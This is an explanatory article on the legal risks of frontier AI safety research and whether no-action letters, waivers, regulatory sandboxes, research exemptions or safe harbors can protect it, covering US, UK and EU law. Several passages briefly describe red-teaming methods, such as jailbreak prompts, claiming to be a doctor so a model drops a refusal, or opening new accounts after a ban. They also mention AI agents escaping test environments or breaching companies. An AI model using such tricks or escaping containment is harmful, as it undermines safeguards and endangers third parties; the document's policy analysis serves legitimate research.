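# Can no-action letters, regulatory sandboxes and research exemptions safely host frontier AI safety research?

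## What is a discretionary exemption, and how does it differ from a right?

A discretionary exemption is relief from a legal rule that an authority may grant, refuse or withdraw by its own judgement. Such exemptions are common. American aviation officials excuse drone operators from some flight rules, mine-safety officials let a mine replace one precaution with another, and staff at financial regulators write letters saying they will not recommend enforcement action against a firm whose plans are of uncertain legality. The holder of a right can enforce it in court even if an official would rather refuse, whereas the holder of a discretionary exemption depends on the official's continued agreement, subject to any limits courts place on the official's freedom to withdraw it.

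Some research into the safety of advanced AI is hazardous or legally doubtful, and discretionary exemptions are one way to let it go ahead. Suppose a university team wants to test whether a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, can break into computer systems. The work needs servers, a separate network and several specialist staff, so a few years' funding must be committed at the start. The university's lawyers cannot say whether every part of the plan is lawful. Before buying equipment or hiring anyone, the team therefore writes to a regulator and asks for assurance. The regulator could reply in several ways, some of which would protect the team much more than others.

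### The research the team has in mind

Lawmakers and researchers define "frontier" differently. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI covers general, adaptable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, so the set of models it covers changes as the technology does. Anyone drafting an exemption has to choose between these approaches. A computing threshold lets a team know in advance whether its model counts as frontier, but it leaves out a smaller model with strong hacking skills. A capability test would include that model, but the team would have to argue that it qualifies.

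The team might begin with red-teaming, which means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its failures. For example, it might coax a model into writing attack code that the model should have refused to write. But red-teaming exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, and they rarely measure how much more a person could do with that content than with an ordinary web search.

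To learn whether the attack would work, the team needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. Evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such tests as necessary for judging certain hazards, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons knowledge and deception, and gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a model increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Governments want the results too. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

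An exemption would solve only part of the team's problem, because lifting a prohibition does not oblige a company to open its model. Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes levels of access, from "black-box", where the evaluator has little beyond the model's replies, to "white-box", where the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings.

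### The forms relief can take

A **no-action letter** is a written statement by an agency's staff that they will not recommend enforcement against a described activity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, would not be the agency to ask about hacking tests, but its regulation on these letters is a useful template. Under that regulation, *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* (eCFR), the team would have to name itself, set out all the material facts, certify that they are true, cite the law against it as well as the law in its favour, and report any later material change. It could not ask about a purely hypothetical plan or, except in extraordinary circumstances, about work already done. Silence from the staff would not count as approval. A letter would bind only the division that issued it, and only the team could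 rely on it.

When the agency drew up these terms, some firms asked that third parties be able to rely on a letter without seeking their own. CFTC's *Requests for Exemptive, No-Action and Interpretative Letters* (1998), the notice adopting the regulation, records that the agency refused because each letter rests on its own facts. The notice also reproduces the standard warning at the foot of such letters, that changed or omitted facts "might render this letter void". This condition is awkward for people who study AI models, since a developer may replace the model under test before the project ends. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, is a little more generous. Its staff sometimes let others rely on a letter if their facts are substantially similar, though SEC's *No Action Letters*, its guide for investors, adds that staff may change their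 position.

A **waiver** is an agency's advance decision to excuse someone from a legal requirement. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" only when Congress has expressly given the agency that power, and "exemption" when the power is implied (*Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, 2017). Agencies use the terms less consistently. The CFTC, for example, calls its version an exemptive letter, which binds the whole Commission.

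A **regulatory sandbox** is a supervised programme in which selected participants test a product or service for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The European Union's AI Act now provides for AI versions, open to "providers or prospective providers" of AI systems. That phrase fits a company with a product better than a university testing somebody else's model. The programme is different from the isolated test environment, also called a sandbox, in which the team would run its experiments.

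A **research exemption** is a provision in a statute or regulation that excludes defined research from a rule. Researchers don't have to ask for it unless the text requires approval. For example, a Michigan bill on AI developers leaves "evaluating the foundation model" out of its definition of deploying one. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) notes that this protects a laboratory testing its own model but not a researcher who uses that model to test someone else's system.

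A **safe harbor** is a promise or rule that people will not be punished or sued for conduct that meets stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbor, which would shield good-faith research from some liability, and a technical one, which would stop the companies from closing researchers' accounts. The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. If it were, the promise would be a discretionary exemption granted by a company instead of a regulator.

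The table gives the usual position for each form. Individual statutes and programmes vary.

| Form of relief | Who grants it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Reasons due on withdrawal? | Can the holder appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff | The issuing division; not the agency's leaders, other agencies or private plaintiffs | Until staff withdraw it, its term ends or the facts change | Courts disagree | Often not within the agency; courts disagree about review |
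| Waiver | The agency, or staff with delegated power | The agency; not other agencies, nor people suing under other laws | A stated term, or indefinitely | Usually, because courts can often review the decision | Depends on the agency |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervising authority | That authority, within the agreed plan | A limited time | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |
| Research exemption | The legislature, or an agency by regulation | Everyone who could enforce that rule, including private plaintiffs; no effect on other laws | Until repeal or amendment | None from a legislature; an agency must justify repealing a regulation | The researcher can raise it as a defence in court |
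| Safe harbor | A company by promise, or a legislature by statute | A company's promise binds that company alone; a statute binds more widely | While the promise or statute stands | For a company's promise, only if its terms require them | For a company's promise, only if its terms allow it |

The disagreement over no-action letters comes from a case about PredictIt, a betting market on political events. In that case, one federal appeals court treated such a letter as a licence, although at least four others had long taken a contrary view. Connor Raso explains the disagreement in Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt’s legal struggle could hamper regulators*.

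The research exemption is the closest thing in the table to a right, because a researcher who meets its terms doesn't depend on anyone's discretion. But a legislature has to write those terms before it knows what experiments people will want to run, and the Michigan example shows how easily the wording can fail to fit them. A no-action letter can follow one team's plan in detail, but relief that fits this closely also tends to be the easiest to lose.

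Waivers fall in between. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018) describes a dispute over a rule that telephone handsets must work with hearing aids. Many providers missed the deadline and asked the Federal Communications Commission for waivers. The agency granted many of them but refused companies that it thought had not tried hard enough. Those companies sued and lost, because the agency only had to explain adequately why it treated similar parties differently. A research team in their position would be entitled to an explanation but not to a waiver.

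### Enforcement discretion, and why agencies like relief they can take back

No-action letters are based on enforcement discretion, a regulator's freedom to choose which violations to pursue. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency must weigh whether its resources are better spent on another violation, whether it would win, and whether the case fits its wider policies, and that it can judge these matters better than a court. The Court added that a refusal to act generally coerces nobody and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict. Congress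 can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles" and argued that courts should review refusals with deference.

The ruling gives the university team only limited protection. An agency may leave the team's tests alone, and a neighbour who fears those tests will struggle to make the agency step in. But inaction this year gives the team no assurance about next year. It also does not stop anyone else with legal standing from suing, as Dowd notes in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a summary of the case. By contrast, Nielson points out that courts can sometimes review a waiver granted in advance, because the agency has then authorised conduct that would otherwise be unlawful.

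Agencies have practical reasons to prefer the informal forms. General rules fit some situations badly, and rewriting them is slow. In 1970 ACUS called the SEC's no-action process, which told shareholders whether they could sell unregistered stock, "an outstanding example of administrative accessibility and pragmatism". The SEC (1980) reported that a single division was issuing more than a thousand no-action and interpretive letters a year. Staff can answer so many requests because each letter covers only one applicant and one set of facts, and the agency's leaders remain free to disagree with it. Raso compares the arrangement to a handshake, and predicts that if courts make letters hard to withdraw, agencies will write fewer of them, with less analysis and more disclaimers.

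Keeping relief narrow also keeps staff from using it to make general policy. In *Directive of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert on the Use of Staff Letters*, CFTC chairman Tarbert (2020) told staff to reserve no-action relief for firms in transition to a new rule, for extraordinary circumstances such as a market crisis, and for "square pegs", meaning activities the rules weren't written for. The hacking study looks like a square peg, but if fifty universities wanted to run one, a general rule would fit Tarbert's directive better.

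Discretionary exemptions can be unfair, because an agency that may excuse anyone may excuse its favourites. Nielson also cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein's warning that officials will overregulate if they know they can hand out exceptions afterwards. Nielson surveyed nine American agencies and found that their practices varied widely. The Federal Aviation Administration had received over 16,000 requests concerning drones in about a year and granted roughly a quarter of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and payments, had set up a no-action programme and issued one letter. Its officials wanted more applicants and were not certain why so few came, but two possible reasons were the expense of being first and the publicity. Publicity would probably be a bigger problem for a team studying hacking than for a lender, since a full statement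 of the facts would describe the team's methods.

### Coverage, reliability and the safety of outsiders

Whether this kind of relief can safely host frontier AI safety research depends on three separate factors, and a form of relief can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is whether the relief applies to everything the researchers will do. The university's plan may fall under a regulator's rules, the criminal law on computer access and the terms of service of the company that supplies the model. A no-action letter from the regulator binds neither the prosecutor nor the company. State legislation has not filled this gap so far. Disclose.io's review of ten state AI bills, four of them now law, found no safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

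Relief is reliable if this team can sign contracts and hire people on the strength of it. The CFPB's record on this is discouraging. Under the policy that the CFPB (2025) announced in January of that year, a letter would lapse automatically once the product no longer matched its description, unless the holder obtained an amended letter. By May the agency had withdrawn that policy and a companion policy on sandbox approvals (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025), so a team that had spent those months preparing an application could not have submitted it.

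The safety of outsiders means that people who never agreed to the research are protected from it. Permission changes the team's legal position but does not by itself keep a model inside its isolated test environment. Some agencies make safety a condition of relief. According to Nielson, mine-safety officials let a mine depart from a standard only if the alternative is at least as safe or if following the standard would itself endanger miners at that site. They publish the request, take comments and send investigators, which takes about nine months on average, much longer than the quick letter that agencies and applicants both like. The mine-safety test also works only if someone can measure the danger. A mining engineer can compare two ways of working near a gas well, but the *Singapore Consensus* concedes that established methods of evaluating AI models cannot give high-confidence estimates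 of worst-case risk. A regulator applying the test to the university's experiment would therefore have to rely largely on judgement.

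## Which laws make AI safety research legally risky?

The university team's plan could fall under half a dozen laws, and its legal risk depends heavily on whose permission it has. In-house staff test their employer's model, contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, and independent researchers have no such agreement and usually use the model as ordinary customers. Consent from the company under test removes most of the risk under hacking and fraud law, according to Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler's *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), an analysis of how American law applies to academic testing. But a company's consent does not make it legal to create material that criminal law bans outright.

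### Hacking

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for instance, the person acted for financial gain. Deliberately damaging a computer with code can carry up to ten years. Federal prosecutors enforce the Act, and companies can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

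*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts how Congress passed a narrow law in 1984 and later widened it. When that paper appeared, lawyers had little guidance for researchers who wanted to attack a machine-learning system. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) had observed that judges had seldom needed to decide how existing law applied to such attacks.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database did not exceed authorised access, because he had permission to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By the same logic, a customer who asks a chatbot for malware through a valid account is probably breaking the company's rules but not the CFAA. A customer who tricks the model into revealing other users' data faces more legal risk, as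 does one who returns after the company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

The team's own hacking tests would be lawful under the CFAA if the model attacked only the university's servers, because the university can authorise that. The same applies to a developer's staff who test on their employer's servers. Neither the university nor the developer can authorise an attack on anyone else's server, which an AI agent might reach if it escaped its isolated test environment. The CFAA requires intent, so prosecutors would find it difficult to bring a case over an accident. They would have an easier case against a team that knew its network was not fully isolated and ran the test anyway.

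Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a broader basic offence. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by making a computer perform any function to access a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors need not show that the attempt succeeded or did any damage, and the maximum sentence is two years. Good motives are no defence. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told members of Parliament that the Act treats unauthorised access as an offence even when the purpose is defensive, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026). Section 3A also makes it a crime to supply tools believing they are likely to be used for hacking, which a team should consider before publishing working attack code.

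The heaviest sentences come under section 3ZA, which covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage. In July 2026 a London court gave two young men five and a half years each under that section for an attack on Transport for London. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack cost an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. These were only the second convictions under section 3ZA, after a case concerning an employee of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Neither case resembles good-faith security research, so the long sentences are poor evidence of what a researcher should expect.

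### Britain's promised research defence

British researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defence, a ground for acquittal written into the Computer Misuse Act (CMA). In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis promised one for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". In February 2026, the opposition's Ben Spencer tabled a clause that would have required the government to review the need for a defence within twelve months (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill. That bill was still forthcoming in the summer, when several members of the House of Lords raised the issue again, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

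The legal defence the UK government is planning looks much narrower than its stated aim to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. The outlet's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* also reports that only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 skilled workers.

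This would be almost useless for tests of AI hacking, because a dangerous-capability evaluation has to continue after the model finds a flaw to see whether it can exploit it. Accredited researchers would also have to do the work personally, and the plans don't address whether an AI agent's actions would count as theirs. Officials reportedly worry that a broad defence would protect criminals too. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting hackers. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

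### Technical locks, terms of service and fraud

Section 1201 of the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Injured parties can sue, and a court may award $200 to $2,500 for each act. Prosecutors can seek up to five years in prison for a first offence, but only against people who acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. The criminal penalties don't apply to nonprofit educational institutions.

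Some AI researchers feared that a model's safeguards might count as a lock. In 2024 they asked for an exemption and did not get one, partly because the Copyright Office thought they didn't need it. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, the office concluded that researchers do not bypass a lock when they use jailbreak prompts, open a new account after a ban, or get around limits on how fast a user can send requests. A researcher who breaks encryption to study a problem such as discrimination by a model would still be at risk, because the existing protections mostly cover security work.

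That conclusion applies only to section 1201. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is still breaking a contract, and may be accessing the service without authorisation under the CFAA. Fraud law may also apply if the new account is in a false name.

Contract law is the simplest of these. A company's terms of service bind its customers, and only the company can enforce them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief based on that work, says the terms did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to American national security. A company that sues over a breach will seldom recover much. Xiao and colleagues put the usual damages at or near zero unless the researcher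 has seriously harmed the service. Closing the researcher's account is cheaper for the company and can end the study.

State legislation could make companies quicker to block security researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. A developer trying to comply would have an obvious reason to block anyone whose prompts look like hacking, and security researchers' prompts often do.

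Fraud gets less attention. Xiao and colleagues planned a study of online age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. They designed it to avoid unauthorised access, then found that deception was the larger legal problem. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it worked. It carries up to twenty years in prison.

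Red-teamers routinely deceive people or machines, for instance by telling a model that the user is a doctor to see whether it will drop a refusal. The difficult element of fraud is property. The Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property, so a tester who tricks a system into revealing company secrets can't rely solely on the defense that nobody made any money. But a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover journalists because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. Courts haven't settled whether fooling a computer counts as fraud. Prosecutors argued that it did in their case against Aaron Swartz, who disguised a computer's network address while downloading academic articles in bulk, but the case never went to trial.

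As precautions, Xiao and colleagues recommend that researchers pay the normal price for access and, where possible, design the test so that they learn only whether the system would have let them in.

### Output that is illegal whoever asks for it

Some safety tests are legally risky because the model's output may itself be illegal. American federal law prohibits producing, distributing, receiving or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from real ones. Receiving or distributing them carries five to twenty years in prison. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to twenty if the images show young children. Federal law has no general exception for research, so a tester who prompts an image model to check that it refuses may commit a serious crime if it produces such an image. British law also covers realistic computer-generated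 images, and making one carries up to ten years, but in November 2025 ministers announced a plan to let authorised testers do this work. Prosecutors enforce these laws, and the developer's consent to a test is irrelevant.

Export controls can apply even when research never leaves the United States. The Commerce Department restricts the transfer of certain technical information, including know-how for producing dangerous pathogens and developing some hacking tools. Showing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as an export. Wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. If the university team asks a model for help making a toxin and gets a detailed, accurate answer, it may need a licence before letting a doctoral student from abroad read the transcript.

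Universities normally rely on an exclusion for fundamental research, which covers results researchers intend to publish. A careful team would not publish a working recipe for a toxin, but withholding it weakens the team's claim to the exclusion and can therefore increase its legal risk.

Biosecurity rules mostly concern physical materials. Anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens or toxins must register with the federal government, and knowingly possessing them without registration can bring five years in prison. A model's written instructions are not physical materials, so these rules start to matter when evaluators test the instructions in a laboratory.

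### Antitrust and shared safety findings

Antitrust law applies to dealings between competitors. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations carry up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil cases, and injured private parties can sue for three times their losses.

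If one laboratory finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model and warns the rival, the warning does little to limit competition. But if the two then agree to delay their next releases until both have fixed the flaw, they have made the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent.

The public argument in 2026 has mostly been about agreements to slow AI development. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern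 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators nevertheless supported an exemption and tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Joint work on security is easier to defend. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security collaboration. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The Justice Department will already review a proposed arrangement and state whether it currently intends to challenge it, a process that closely resembles a no-action letter. That is probably enough for laboratories that only want to exchange test results. A coordinated slowdown would need much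 more, but it is a commercial decision, not research.

### Who needs permission most?

How much permission researchers need depends on more than whether they are developers running internal tests. The table compares the risks for each kind of researcher.

| Law | In-house staff | Contracted evaluators | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking laws | Low, unless a test touches someone else's system | Low within the terms of the contract | High if they enter restricted systems or return after a ban |
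| Section 1201 | Low | Low with the developer's permission | Low for jailbreak prompts, higher for breaking encryption |
| Terms of service | Rarely relevant | The contract sets the limits | High risk of losing the account, low risk of damages |
| Fraud | Low | Low if the developer agreed to the deception | Uncertain if they use false identities or obtain secrets |
| Child abuse imagery | High | High | High |
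| Export controls and biosecurity | Depends on the output and who sees it | The same | The same |
| Antitrust | Arises in agreements with rival developers | Unusual | Unusual |

The claim holds for the first four rows, where a developer can consent to attacks on its own property, but not for the next two. There, in-house staff may even face more legal risk than independent researchers, because they can switch off a model's safeguards and so are more likely to get the forbidden answer. A developer with engineers from a dozen countries also has more export-control questions to settle than a researcher working alone.

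Among researchers outside the developer, contracted evaluators have the safest legal position, but Xiao and colleagues warn that a company may steer the research it permits. Bug bounties, in which companies reward people for reporting flaws, may require researchers to keep their findings secret or wait a long time before publishing. Government invitations to report flaws can offer even less legal protection. The Home Office now accepts reports of flaws in its systems but tells researchers not to break any applicable law. Campaigners told The Record that this leaves researchers open to prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

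### Does legal fear change what researchers do?

Many people in the field believe that legal risk deters AI safety research, but few have measured the effect. The 2020 paper on adversarial machine learning reported security researchers' complaint that the CFAA had a chilling effect, and supposed that research on attacking models was "likely no different". More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor for AI evaluation, according to Stanford HAI. The signatures are good evidence of concern, but we can't tell from them how many signatories had dropped a project.

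Xiao and colleagues write that a university may press its researchers to back off to avoid becoming the test case for a new legal theory. Funders may withdraw, and publishers may decline work that someone has called unlawful, even if the accusation is weak. A tenured professor can take legal risks that a graduate student on a visa cannot. But Xiao and colleagues also say that many academics never consider legal risk, or assume that their ethics board has dealt with it. If so, fear of legal trouble may be keeping cautious institutions out of the field while less careful researchers carry on.

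In Britain, the fear may also have moved some work abroad. Industry bodies say, without giving figures, that some firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. The Record also describes a researcher who entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later raised the legal risk with a senior police officer. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups reply that nobody can get professional insurance, or instruct colleagues to do the same work, based on such an assurance.

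## Would a regulatory sandbox admit frontier safety research?

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority reads the plan in advance, agrees to it in writing and supervises the work. That offers more than a police officer's assurance that prosecutors will be sensible. But the university team that wants to measure a model's hacking ability would struggle to get in, because most programmes serve companies preparing to bring a product to market. Even if the team were admitted, it might not benefit much, because the programmes were not designed to exempt participants from the laws it fears most.

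### How the EU's AI sandboxes work

Articles 57 to 60 of the EU's AI Act govern its sandboxes. Each member state must have at least one, which it may run alone or share with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 August 2027. When EU legislators provisionally agreed to the postponement in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

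Only Spain was ready. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, as Marcelin reports, and the Spanish AI agency used the experience to write compliance guidelines that December. "High-risk" is the Act's label for systems used in sensitive settings, such as sorting job applicants or deciding university admissions. The Act's duties for such systems did not yet apply to anyone, so the Spanish participants were preparing to comply with the rules and did not need relief from them.

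The European Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, includes their preamble. Any provider or prospective provider of an AI system may apply. A provider is, roughly, someone who develops a system or has one developed, then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The authority running the sandbox considers what legal difficulty the project faces, what regulators would learn from it, whether it serves the public interest and how new the technology is. It may also consider how many projects its staff can handle. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs.

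A rejected sandbox applicant can appeal, and the appeal should include a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision. Someone whose request for a no-action letter fails usually gets much less procedural protection.

**Agreeing a plan.** The participant and the authority then agree on a written plan for developing or testing the system, with safeguards, for a limited period before it goes on the market. The amended Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires this. A draft of the November rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), listed what a plan should contain, including an end date, the legal requirements at issue and, where the risks warrant it, a procedure for handling serious incidents. The draft also let the two sides update the plan by agreement. This would suit AI researchers because,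 if a developer replaced the model halfway through a study, the team could ask to amend its plan, whereas a no-action letter might stop applying.

The authority supervises the tests, giving guidance and looking for risks, particularly to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority must also be involved.

A participant who keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

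Participants remain liable to third parties for any harm their experiments cause. If a model escaped its isolated test environment and disabled a hospital's network, the hospital could seek compensation as if the sandbox did not exist.

The authority can suspend the tests, or end someone's participation, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. The 2025 draft would also have allowed suspension for breaching the plan. Stated grounds are better for researchers than a no-action letter that staff can withdraw when they change their minds, but these grounds don't suit safety research well. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for significant risks, so a successful one might give a cautious official a reason to stop it. A careful team would want the plan to say that finding a dangerous capability is an expected result, and that the tests end only if the containment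 looks unsafe.

When a participant leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the participant's activities and results and, on request, supplies written proof of the activities completed successfully. Regulators who later check the system must take both documents positively into account. Neither document is an approval, and the system must still pass the normal assessment.

### Which rules can give way

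The protection from fines does not suspend the underlying duties. Under Article 57, authorities must use their discretion to support innovation, but only within the limits of the law. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists the inability to relax legal rules among the features that might put companies off. Financial regulators disagreed from the start about whether to relax rules in sandboxes, with some willing to tailor them for participants and more traditional ones refusing.

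Article 59 contains the one substantial relaxation, which concerns personal data. Data protection law normally restricts the reuse of personal data collected for another purpose. Inside a sandbox, a participant may reuse it to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as public health, energy or the resilience of critical infrastructure, but only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. The participant must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards. This might help a company building a tool to spot intruders in real network records, but a team measuring how well a model attacks dummy servers has little use for personal data.

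Article 60 covers the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider submits a test plan to the national authority, and in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't object within 30 days. Tests can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit a trial of a recruitment tool on real applicants, but they are of little use to a hacking study, where nobody can count on reversing an attack on a stranger's computer and the main precaution is to keep the model away from the real world.

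### Could the university team get in?

The first obstacle is the word "provider", since the team has nothing to market. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, has asked which systems the sandboxes are for, given that one of their main aims is to help participants comply with the Act. Ahern answers that companies preparing to sell high-risk systems are the obvious audience. The 2025 draft rules would have confirmed this by requiring a system that was not yet on the market or was about to change substantially, and by directing authorities to consider the "maturity and economic viability" of a proposal. The preamble to the adopted rules still mentions maturity but not economic viability, which is a little better for researchers.

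The team could get round the obstacle in two ways. It could turn its test software into a tool it means to release, and apply as that tool's prospective provider. The adopted preamble counts improved safety performance as a form of innovation, so an authority could defend admitting such a project. The team could instead apply jointly with the model's developer, because the draft let providers apply in partnership with "other relevant third parties". But a developer willing to share an application would presumably also consent to the tests, and the team would then have much less need of a sandbox.

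Without it, admission would do little to reduce the team's legal risks. The AI Act's fines were never the team's main worry, since the Act already excludes systems built solely for scientific research. Even if a police authority agreed to help supervise the project, Article 57 would protect the team only from administrative fines, not from criminal charges.

### The EU-level sandbox and the Council's recommendation

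The Digital Omnibus may eventually bring frontier models closer to a sandbox. A new paragraph in Article 57 allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, to set up its own sandbox. It would admit AI systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, typically a chatbot from the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

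The AI Office is also a more plausible supervisor than most national authorities, because it already has to understand what frontier models can do. But nobody can plan around this sandbox yet, because the adopted text gives no start date and leaves the decision to the AI Office. When the law firm CMS described the Commission's proposal in January (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), it expected the sandbox to operate from 2028. The adopted text also gives priority to small and medium-sized firms, few of which train frontier models. The sandbox would still be for providers, so an independent evaluator would again need to enter with the developer.

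On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, announced common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. Such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Council wants countries to set clear conditions on eligibility and liability, have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could do harm, and help firms plan how to reach the market afterwards. Governments do not have to follow these principles. Divissenko (2026) writes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's September proposal looked like a modest, non-binding exercise, but he thinks it could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

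The recommendation does not change Article 57. According to the Commission's outline of its proposal, carried by Europalov, the new framework is for fields that EU legislation does not already cover. But the outline names researchers as users of sandboxes, alongside companies and public authorities. A government could use these principles to build a programme for hacking evaluations under national law, with its own rules on who may enter. If it wanted the exemption to cover criminal law, it would have to involve its prosecutors and probably its parliament.

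### Utah and Texas

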